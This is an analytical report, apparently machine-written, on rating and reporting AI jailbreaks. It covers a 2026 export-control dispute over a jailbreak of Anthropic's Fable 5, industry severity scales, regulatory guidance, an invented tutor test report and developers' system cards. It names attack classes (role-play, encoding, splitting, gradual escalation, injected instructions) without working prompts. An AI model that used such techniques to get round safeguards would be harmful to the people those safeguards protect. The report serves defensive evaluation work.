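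The officials quoted in the press offered no comparison of their own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a Politico report that Anthropic's arguments did not sway officials because they felt that Amazon's findings were "proof" enough.

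One official told Axios that Fable 5 was treated differently because no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official was comparing the underlying models, whereas Anthropic compared the particular answers that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Both could be right, because the answers may have been ordinary even if the same technique, pushed further, might have drawn out help that weaker models can't give. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it hasn't reported in its posts how many other tasks anyone tried it on. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the answers Amazon's researchers obtained, but neither side has shown what else the technique could draw out.

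Anthropic's description of the result also changed slightly. Its June 12 statement mentioned only the finding of flaws. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code in its June 30 post, where it called the whole result routine defensive work. In July, however, it listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The code was probably harmless, since every model tested could write it, but it still looks like something the safeguards should have stopped.

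The dispute was partly about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them as a rule would essentially halt new releases.

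### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, quicker warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

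Nobody outside the talks can say which of these changes persuaded the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* described this as unclear at the time. Lutnick's announcement referred to "diversion risks", the risk that a technology reaches people who shouldn't have it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* had already tied the controls to one such risk, so the jailbreak may have been only part of the government's concern.

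The 99% figure covers only the one technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't say how many versions of it were tested, or whether anyone who knew about the new classifier tried to get around it. It says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This opinion is hard to use without knowing which attacks the researchers tried, how many hours they spent and what results they got. It also applies equally to the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past.

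Two wider searches provide some evidence about Fable 5, but little about failures of this kind. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total and found no universal jailbreak. The safeguards they tested did not include the new classifier, and Amazon reported its narrow jailbreak two days after release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported at the end of July that FAR.AI's prepared attacks had produced no universal jailbreak either, but FAR.AI would probably have recorded a technique as narrow as Amazon's as a failed attack.

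### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak gets four scores. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it. The sum of the scores determines the level, but if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

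Anthropic can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. It can do so if, for example, a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can fix the weakness soon. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a database attack found in ordinary tutorials is CJS-0.

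By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding involved no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0 however easy the technique was to use. If the government was right that the technique gave access to something new, the other three scores would also count. The scale would therefore have reduced much of the June argument to whether the technique added any capability, which someone would still have had to determine.

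### The Frontier Model Forum's four scores

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the standard system for scoring ordinary software vulnerabilities, and describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

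| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
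| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure how serious the jailbreak is, and the last two measure how likely someone is to find and use it. The framework adds the scores to produce a final rating between low and critical, but capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating.

The ceiling exists because the other components matter only if the jailbreak gives an attacker something. For example, a trick might make the school's tutor reveal any answer that is already printed at the back of the textbook. It works on every question, takes one message, and is known to the whole class, but no student gains anything from it. The harm a jailbreak adds is roughly what each use adds multiplied by the number of uses, so this trick adds none however often it is used. Summing the component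 scores would still give it 9 points out of 12, so a rating based on a sum needs a separate rule to bring it down.

The floor presumably deals with the opposite case, a jailbreak that gets the model's full ability on a single task but is very hard to find and use. Such a jailbreak would total only 3 points, though one well-funded attacker could still do serious damage with it.

Take an invented jailbreak with these scores:

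- Capability gain: 1
- Capability scope: 3
- Ease of deployment: 3
- Ease of discovery: 2

The jailbreak gets 4 out of 6 for seriousness and 5 out of 6 for likelihood, or 9 out of 12. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the cut-offs between ratings or the exact form of the ceiling, but if 7 to 9 points means "high" and a capability gain of 1 caps the rating at "medium", the jailbreak would be rated medium. Its reach and ease of use make it worth fixing, but a jailbreak that gave attackers much more capability would be fixed first.

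A capability gain score of 0 compares the jailbroken model with other tools, while a score of 3 compares it with the same model without safeguards, so the two ends of the scale seem to use different baselines. A jailbreak that removed every restriction from a weak model could fit both scores, because even the unrestricted model might do nothing that free tools can't. The comparison with other tools presumably takes priority, and a later version of the scale could make this explicit.

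The forum stresses that a rating of zero means the developer should deal with the jailbreak through ordinary rules and security practice, not that the jailbreak is harmless. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### One failure and a whole search

A severity rating describes one failure that somebody has already found. A coverage statement describes a search, including the classes of attack that testers tried and how hard they tried them. Suppose a company is choosing between two coding assistants:

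| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack classes tried | 6 | 1 |
| Attempts per class | 200 | 5 |
| Jailbreaks found | 1 | 1 |
| Severity rating | High | Low |

Going by the ratings, the company would choose B. But B's testers sent five messages of one kind, and almost anything could have got past them. If F is the set of jailbreaks that testers have found and J is the set of all that exist, then

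highest severity in F ≤ highest severity in J.

A longer search can only raise the left-hand side. A developer that looks hard for jailbreaks will therefore tend to report worse ratings than one that barely looks, even if their systems are equally good. This is a reason to be wary of ranking models by their worst known jailbreak.

The low rating is also not evidence that B's next jailbreak will be minor. The official complaint in June was that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated. Rating the finding CJS-0 would not have answered that complaint, because whether a failure is isolated depends on what else an attacker could find.

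A jailbreak's severity rating can depend on how widely the rater tested it. To score its scope, somebody has to try it on other targets and tasks. A score of zero may mean that the technique failed on 50 other tasks, or that nobody tried any. The rater should report which, since a user who adapts will try to extend a technique that has worked once.

### Setting priorities

Even so, developers need a way to decide what to fix first. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in a single model, and a company with an open reporting channel may receive many more reports of narrow ones. Kumari describes the forum's framework as a way to identify the most serious of them. Anthropic plans to base its response on its own scale, with immediate countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks and a team monitoring the main reporting channels around the clock.

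Ratings can also give a developer grounds for leaving a jailbreak unpatched. The June patch made Fable 5 refuse more ordinary programming requests in order to block a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new. With an agreed rating, the company might have been able to argue that the patch would do more harm to legitimate users than its benefits justified. A government that accepted the same scale would also have to say how severe a finding must be to justify suspending a model.

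However, narrow jailbreaks shouldn't automatically get the lowest priority. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains, and that outside researchers need effective ways to report them. Both scales can account for this danger, since Anthropic can raise a rating on its scale and the forum's scale includes the floor.

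### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak, with identical model behaviour, would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

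Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools attackers already have is sensible for deciding what to fix this week, but over several years it could hide a large change. Suppose free tools give an attacker 50 points of ability, and a jailbreak must add at least 5 points to score above zero. Ten developers then release models one after another, each 4 points more capable than the last and each easy to jailbreak. Every jailbreak scores zero because it adds only 4 points to what was already available, yet attackers end up with 90 points. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warned that this effect, which it called "risk creep", can occur when developers judge their models by the risk they add to what already exists. It also warned that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

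The baseline can also be inadequate because another company's safeguards are poor. Tom's Hardware includes less protected language models among the alternatives that can make a jailbreak worthless to an attacker. If one company's model gives out dangerous help freely, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a well-defended model scores zero. That score accurately measures what the attacker gains, but it isn't evidence that either company's defences are good. A rating would be easier to interpret later if it came with a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, because readers could then see whether a falling score reflected better safeguards or more capable alternatives.

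### Who does the scoring

The companies whose models would receive the ratings founded the forum that wrote the framework. Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. Anthropic published its draft three weeks after the suspension, and the first test in the draft is the same argument the company had just been making to the government.

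The argument may well be right, and developers know more than anyone else about how people attack their models. Amazon's part in Anthropic's draft also complicates the matter, since Amazon both invests in Anthropic and reported the jailbreak. The bigger worry is who measures capability gain, because whoever chooses the comparison models and runs the tests will largely decide the rating. In June, Anthropic published its own comparison, though it had the most to gain from a low score. CAISI already tests Anthropic's safeguards, so it could run such comparisons and publish which models it used and what they could do.

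## What published guidance asks a red-team report to state

Developers now have schemes for rating a single jailbreak, but much less guidance on describing a whole search for jailbreaks. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, suggests steps firms can take but imposes no duties. Ofcom saw no clear consensus on how to do red-teaming, what skills it needs or what it should produce. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues noted that companies and regulators were already treating red-teaming as a key part of their plans, although significant questions remained about what the term meant and what role it could play in regulation.

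More specific guidance has appeared since. Most of it is voluntary, and very little of it deals with which attacks the testers tried.

### The EU's code of practice

The most demanding document is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting say on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it helps companies meet under the EU's AI Act are law. The chapter would not normally cover the supplier of the school's tutor, which builds on somebody else's model.

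A company that signs must send a Model Report to the AI Office, which oversees these companies for the Commission, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must describe each version of the model and how the safeguards differ between versions, list the topics the model should refuse, and include the system prompt. It must also give the results, tasks and scoring method for every relevant evaluation, and describe the limitations of the safeguards. The evaluations must test how well the safeguards hold up under "adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking.

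The chapter also says that testers should be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They should have enough computing power and staff, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The Model Report describes the access and resources the company provided. That isn't quite the same as the effort the testers spent, since a team given 20 days may have spent two of them on jailbreaks.

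The chapter does not require a list of the attack classes that testers tried or left out. It is much more concrete about theft of the model's weights, describing the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, and listing the protections in an appendix. For jailbreaks, the testers have to match the misusers in the company's own risk scenarios, so a company whose scenarios assume weak attackers can test against weak attacks.

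The AI Office could work out some of the coverage itself, because the company has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. But if 10% of the attacks in a test used gradual escalation, five random samples would contain none of them about 59% of the time (0.9^5), so the office could conclude very little from their absence. The office can ask for more samples and for a detailed description of the evaluations and their strategies, which would probably show which attacks were tested. The public can't request these details, and companies publish only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

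If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for safety, the code requires it to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The company must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. However, it may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and the code does not specifically require it to attack a patched safeguard with new methods. A company could therefore rerun its old jailbreaks and argue that this is enough.

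### Recommendations and unfinished standards

The UK AI Security Institute approaches the problem from the developer's claim. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help out of the system, others keep the person out altogether, and a third group keeps the first two working over time.
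3. Gather evidence of how well they work, with third parties either producing it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and show this explanation to outsiders.

The institute also offers developers a template of questions and suggests that they publish redacted versions of their justifications, though all of its guidance is advisory. Under the third step, developers can use red-teaming, automated attacks and static tests on existing datasets as evidence, which is reasonable if they say which they used. The same percentage can mean very different things depending on whether it comes from a static test or an adaptive search, as the retest of twelve defences showed.

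GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* goes further on results, recommending that developers report how easily users can bypass the safeguards, how the model performs after a bypass, and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. Developers would report these results for each major deployment, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI also wants results for each category of biological risk, but a developer could provide these after testing only one class of attack.

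The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) may eventually produce firmer guidance in its ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. ISO (2025) published Part 2, on choosing tests according to risk, in November 2025. Part 7 will cover red-teaming, and ISO says its scope includes identifying attack vectors. The project began in April 2025. In August 2026, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page for the project, still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage. Part 8 will cover chatbots, including how to interpret and document results, and ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft. Both parts could still be delayed. According to ISO, Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached its final draft when it went back to the committee in October 2025. Once finished, a standard is binding only if a law or contract refers to it.

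| Guidance | Binding? | Classes tried | Classes left out | Effort | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (European Commission) | Voluntary, but tied to legal duties | Tests and methods, with no list of classes | No | Access and resources provided | New assessment after some changes, and regular updates |
| Five steps (AI Security Institute) | No | No | No | No set measure | Regular reassessment |
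| GovAI's seven recommendations | No | Risk categories only | No | Ease of bypass | Reassessment after new findings |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Unfinished | Attack vectors are in scope | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The table lists no requirement for a report to state which attack classes the testers left out. Such a requirement would have revealed that the school's supplier had no escalation prompts in its test set.

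### Eight things to state

A short coverage statement could fill the gap. The eight items below are a synthesis, and no single document asks for all of them.

1. **The system version and its active safeguards.** The EU code, the institute's second step and GovAI all support this. It matters because developers keep changing their systems, as OpenAI did after the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5.
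2. **The restriction, the definition of failure, and the judge's error rate.** The institute's first step covers the restriction. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, similarly argue that testing against clear product specifications should come before testing against abstract principles. The EU code covers scoring. MLCommons provides the precedent for publishing a judge's errors.
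3. **The attack classes tried, under a named taxonomy.** This comes from MLCommons and from Damianakis and Psounis. It should include the taxonomy's version.
4. **The classes not tried, and why.** None of the guidance in the table requires this. The item follows from the worst-case definition of robustness.
5. **The attackers' access, knowledge and freedom to adapt.** Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, treat access and the make-up of the team as choices that the organiser has to make. Freedom to adapt comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*.
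6. **The people, hours, queries and cost.** The EU code covers the resources provided. The UK institute measures expert hours and FAR.AI measures dollars, and a report can easily give both.
7. **Results by class with their uncertainty, the best attack found, and over-refusal.** The EU code counts sample sizes and statistical significance among the signs of a rigorous evaluation. GovAI asks for false positives. The best attack is there because an adaptive user will choose it.
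8. **The fixes made since, and whether anyone retested them with fresh attacks.** The EU code and the institute both call for reassessment. The requirement for fresh attacks comes from the evidence on patches, which often work only on the classes used to train them.

The two most useful of these items are probably the attack classes left out and the best attack found, because an average hides them most easily.

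### The statement for the school's tutor

Suppose the supplier tests its tutor before the exam season. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Item | The supplier's statement |
|---|---|
| 1. System | Version 3.1 of the tutor, with system instructions and output filter switched on. Account bans were off. |
| 2. Restriction and failure | The tutor must not give the answer to any of 50 exam questions. A program flags replies that contain an answer, and a teacher confirms them. The teacher also read 200 replies that the program had passed and found 2 leaks. |
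| 3. Classes tried | Role-play, encoding and splitting, from version 2 of the supplier's list of five classes. |
| 4. Classes not tried | Gradual escalation, because the test program sends only single messages. Machine-optimised text, because pupils are unlikely to have the skill or computing power. |
| 5. Attackers | Two employees who had read the system instructions. They wrote every message in advance and could not revise one after a refusal. |
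| 6. Effort | 12 hours of staff time, 1,000 messages and £30 in model fees. |
| 7. Results: role-play | 4 leaks in 700 attempts. The best prompt worked on 2 of 50 questions (4%, 95% interval 1% to 13%). |
| 7. Results: encoding | 3 leaks in 150 attempts. The best prompt worked on 2 of 50 questions (4%, 1% to 13%). |
| 7. Results: splitting | 13 leaks in 150 attempts. The best prompt worked on 11 of 50 questions (22%, 13% to 35%). |
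| 7. Results: over-refusal | The tutor refused 1 of 150 ordinary questions and 11 of 150 legitimate questions that resemble cheating. |
| 8. Fixes | The supplier trained the filter on the 13 splitting leaks and released version 3.2, which blocked all 13 when replayed. Nobody has tried fresh attacks on it. |

The supplier's reason for leaving out machine-optimised text is better than its reason for leaving out escalation. Pupils probably can't run a program that searches for such text, although one of them could copy a string that somebody else had found. The supplier left out escalation because of a limitation in its test program, even though pupils can send as many messages as they like. A list of omissions without reasons would not have made this obvious.

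The report should also give separate over-refusal figures for ordinary questions and questions that look like cheating. The combined rate is 4% (12 refusals in 300), but the tutor refused about 7% of the questions that looked like cheating, such as those from pupils checking their own working.

### "98% of attacks blocked"

The tutor gave away an answer in 20 of the 1,000 attempts, so the supplier's brochure could truthfully print "98% of attacks blocked". Here is that headline beside the coverage statement:

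| In the brochure | In the coverage statement |
|---|---|
| "98%" | 980 of 1,000 attempts, but the best splitting prompt worked on 22% of questions |
| "of attacks" | 700 role-play, 150 encoding and 150 splitting attempts, all in single messages fixed in advance. **Gradual escalation: not tried** |
| "blocked" | As judged by a program that missed 2 leaks in a sample of 200 |

The judge's errors alone could change the headline figure. If the program missed leaks in 1% of the 980 replies it passed, there were about 10 more. The total would then rise by half, from 20 to 30, while the headline figure would fall by only one point, to 97%.

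Testing escalation would not fix the headline figure, either. Suppose the supplier adds 100 escalation attempts and half of them work. The total becomes 70 leaks in 1,100 attempts, and the supplier can now print "94% of attacks blocked" in its brochure. A school would hardly notice the difference, yet pupils would have a method that worked half the time. The supplier therefore has to report results for each class of attack, even when it has tested every class.

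After the fix, the brochure would presumably advertise version 3.2, but the 98% figure is for version 3.1. The supplier knows only that 3.2 blocked 13 attacks that were in its training data. The new version may well be better than 3.1, but it may also refuse more legitimate questions, and nobody has measured that since the change.

Sales material often goes further than a percentage. Take this sentence:

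> Rigorous testing has shown that our tutor is secure against jailbreaks.

The test supports only something like this:

> By our program's count, version 3.1 withheld the answer in 980 of 1,000 single-message attacks using role-play, encoding or splitting. But one splitting prompt worked on 11 of 50 questions. We did not test gradual escalation or attackers who adapt.

The second version is clumsy. Most of its extra length comes from replacing "jailbreaks" with the attacks the employees sent. It also omits "secure", because that word covers attacks nobody has tried yet, and 12 hours of fixed messages can't support that claim. A supplier who wants a shorter, accurate sentence for a brochure could write "We found few leaks in a limited test".

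### Lists and box-ticking

Professional red-teamers may dislike reporting against a list of attack classes. Their best work often comes from noticing something odd and following it, and a list gives a manager a reason to stop them once every class is covered. A developer can also satisfy the list with little effort by sending a handful of weak attacks from each class, and the completed form would make the testing look more thorough than it was. Feffer and colleagues raise a similar concern when they ask in their subtitle whether red-teaming is "security theater".

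This risk is real, and publishing a list probably makes it worse. The statement limits the damage by reporting the number of attempts and the attackers' freedom to adapt next to each tick, so a reader can see how little evidence some ticks provide. Even if the attempts are independent, five failed attempts in a class are consistent with a success rate of up to about 45% (at 95% confidence), and it takes 59 to bring that limit below 5%. A supplier that sends five messages per class can claim to have covered the whole list, but it also has to report how many it sent.

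Even 59 failed attacks are weak evidence if the attacks were poor. Attack quality is harder to judge from a form, and numbers alone don't show it. Outside testers help because they have less reason to go easy, and the institute recommends using third parties for such evidence. Reserving part of the budget for testers who can ignore the list would also help. The EU code already requires some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. With 40 hours, the supplier might spend 25 on the listed classes, leave the other 15 unassigned, and report the two separately. The right split depends on how well the list fits the system, and there isn't much evidence on what works best.

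A list of attack classes requires the supplier to either try some escalation attacks or write "not tried" next to escalation. Without the list, it could leave out escalation and report its 98%, and the school would have no way to know. Even a developer that treats the list as box-ticking and tests every class weakly produces more evidence than one that tests a single class thoroughly and doesn't mention the others, though perhaps not much more.

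The work involved is a lesser worry, because the statement for the tutor fits on a page and the testers already know almost everything in it. Measuring the judge's error rate takes extra work, but reading 200 short replies takes only an afternoon. The EU code lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports, and a small supplier could likewise describe its effort roughly, as long as it still names the classes it left out.

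### Lists that are never complete

No list contains every class of attack, so a developer could try every listed class and still miss the one that matters. The report may still make readers more confident, because "all five classes tried" sounds complete.

Precise wording partly addresses the risk that a supplier's list of attack classes is incomplete. "All five classes in version 2 of the supplier's list" is a much narrower claim than "all classes", and a reader can look up what the list contains. Even an incomplete list helps readers spot known attacks that the supplier left out. Microsoft described its escalation technique in 2024, so a supplier that omits escalation two years later could have known about it.

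Testers can also roughly estimate how incomplete a list is. Suppose people who are free to ignore the supplier's list find 40 different attacks that work on the tutor, and 6 of them fit none of the five classes. Then about 15% of the working attacks that such people find lie outside the list. The estimate depends heavily on who the testers are, since those who learned from the same papers as the people who wrote the list will tend to think of the same attacks. Still, reporting the 6 unclassified attacks is useful to the school, and they give the supplier a starting point for version 3 of its list.

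No statement can list attacks that nobody has thought of. The only remedy is to keep looking for them and to limit how long each result remains valid. Under the EU code, a company has to name the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. The tutor's supplier could end its statement with similar conditions, for example that the results lapse when it changes the underlying model, when pupils start sharing a method that isn't on the list, or after six months. In this case, the results lapsed when it released version 3.2.

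## What developers' system cards report about the attacks they tried

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. It is the closest public equivalent to the coverage statement for the school's tutor. It is usually far longer, but length is a poor guide to coverage. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5 and found that Anthropic relied on success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks.

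Both companies have published several cards since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI amended the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September, but none of the changes it logged concern jailbreaks.

### One model, several systems

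Testers attack a model together with its safeguards, so the model's name alone doesn't identify the system they tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like the June versions, as one underlying model with different safeguards, so a jailbreak result for one doesn't apply to the other.

When Fable's classifiers block a request, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity or Opus 5 on biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester who gets a forbidden answer may have got it from the fallback model after Fable's classifier worked as intended, so the test report has to state which model replied.

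OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. The same message could get an answer on one account and a refusal on another, so readers need to know which setting the testers faced.

What a developer restricts can also change between models. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, except that it now lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do much of this in June, before the government restricted it. The same answers might not count as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1, even if its classifiers were just as easy to get past.

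### Eight items in three documents

The table below shows whether three texts contain the items that a coverage statement should include. The texts are the Astra card's safety overview and jailbreak section, the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside tester's summary of its work on biological misuse. "Not found" means only that the item is missing from that text. The developer may still have run the test, and the rest of either card or SecureBio's full technical report may describe it.

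| Item | GPT-6 Astra, overview and jailbreak section | Fable 5.1, executive summary | GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and active safeguards | Reported: the model without production safeguards | Reported: Fable 5's biology safeguards and updated cyber safeguards | Reported: variants with different layers switched off |
| Definition of failure | Partly reported: meaningful help with a harmful request, with no error rate for the judge | Partly reported: a "critical severity" jailbreak, with no definition | Partly reported: whether the model refused |
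| Attack classes tried | Partly reported: fixed prompts and multi-turn attacks, with no list of techniques | Not found | Not found |
| Classes not tried | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Attackers' access and freedom to adapt | Partly reported: one test fixed, the other adaptive | Not found | Partly reported: access, but not freedom to adapt |
| Effort | Partly reported: results by number of attempts | Not found | Partly reported: dates |
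| Results by class | Partly reported: by subject and type of test | Not found | Not found |
| Retesting after fixes | Partly reported: old jailbreaks replayed and new automated rounds run | Partly reported: changes since Fable 5, but no retest | Reported: the same task on an updated variant |

None of the three texts lists the classes of attack that nobody tried, though an executive summary will naturally give less detail than a full section on jailbreaks. OpenAI names the subjects of its fixed prompts (biology, violence and cybersecurity), but a test can cover all three with a single class of attack.

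### An adaptive test with an attempt budget

The Astra card's most informative passage on jailbreaks describes how OpenAI tested the model against attackers derived from internal red-teaming. These attackers could probe the model, read its answers and change their strategy over several messages. A judge scored each answer by whether it could meaningfully help with a harmful request.

OpenAI reports the result as a function of the attackers' budget. For n attacks on each task,

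defender success = the share of tasks on which all n attacks fail.

The model fails a task if it gives even one harmful answer. The shape of the curve shows more than a single percentage can. A steep fall suggests that repeated attempts make the model fail many tasks, while a flat line suggests that the same few tasks always fail. If the curve is still falling at the end, that suggests a larger budget would have found more failures.

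OpenAI tested its model with attack programs that it had held out of training and describes as quite different from those it trained against. The improvement over earlier models is therefore better evidence of generalisation than an improvement on old jailbreaks would be. But a held-out program might still rely on a class of attack, such as role-play, that the training attacks could have covered thoroughly. The passage doesn't name the techniques used, so readers have to trust OpenAI about how different the programs were.

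The test also covers only the model, because OpenAI ran it without production safeguards such as classifiers. OpenAI says these safeguards make jailbreaks much more difficult, which is likely, but readers can't calculate the combined effect from separate tests of each layer. If an attack has a 10% chance of getting past the model and a 10% chance of getting past the classifier, its chance of getting past both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It would be 1% if the two were independent, but a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other.

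So a reader can judge much of the tests' coverage, including how freely the attackers adapted and how success changed with the number of attempts. Judging the rest would require a list of techniques and the number of messages allowed in each attack.

### "Astra refuses 91.5% of requests"

In its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence does not indicate which attacks are in the set, so the percentage could describe very different systems.

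An overall refusal rate could hide one class of attack that works most of the time. If a test used ten equally common classes, and one worked 85% of the time while the others never worked, the model would still refuse 91.5% of the attacks.

The comparison with Sol depends on how OpenAI chose the attacks. In the Astra card's static test, programs instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models wrote the prompts, and OpenAI acknowledges that it therefore expects lower refusal rates from those models. If the 91.5% comes from a similar set, part of the gap is due to how the prompts were selected.

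This effect can be large. Suppose two models, Sol and Astra, each refuse 91.5% of attacks in general. A tester builds a set of 1,000 prompts, 355 of them chosen because they had worked against Sol. Sol fails on all 355 and refuses 590 of the other 645, for a score of 59%. Astra, which has different weak points, refuses 915 of the 1,000. The scores differ by more than 32 points even though the models are equally robust.

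That extreme case assumes that a prompt that beat Sol once will always do so, and that the two models share no weaknesses, though successive models from one company probably share many. Astra also did better than earlier models in the adaptive test, so some of the improvement is presumably real, but the 91.5% figure can't show how much.

OpenAI took half the prompts in the card's static test from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, which is a useful safeguard. Comparing the refusal rates on the two halves is more informative than averaging them, because an average of 95% could mean 95% on both, or 99% on attacks like those in training and 91% on the rest.

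Readers also need more than the word "adaptive" to judge a test. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports on attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning, a different problem from getting forbidden content. Attackers in an "internal adaptive evaluation" succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and the updated ones. The drop is impressive if the attackers searched for new attacks against the updated defences, but readers would still need to know the best attack's success rate, not just the average.

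### What developers say about fixed attacks

Damianakis and Psounis quote a recent system card in which the developer warns that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". They don't name the developer beside the quotation, but it appears to be Anthropic, because they cite the same document when describing Anthropic's training.

Training a model to resist one form of prompt injection can make it more vulnerable to another. Anthropic trained a model to recognise instructions planted in tool results, but early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted into the conversation. A test limited to tool results would have shown only the improvement.

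Google has drawn a similar lesson, according to Damianakis and Psounis. It trains Gemini on a broad variety of injections because a model trained on hand-written attacks may not withstand unseen ones. For Gemini 4, it rewards its attack program for finding new manipulation techniques but not for rewording old ones.

OpenAI still publishes static jailbreak results, though perhaps less often. Its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a multi-turn jailbreak evaluation in its contents but no separate static one. OpenAI has also retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. Dropping such tests is sensible, but keeping a small version of each would still catch an old weakness that returned.

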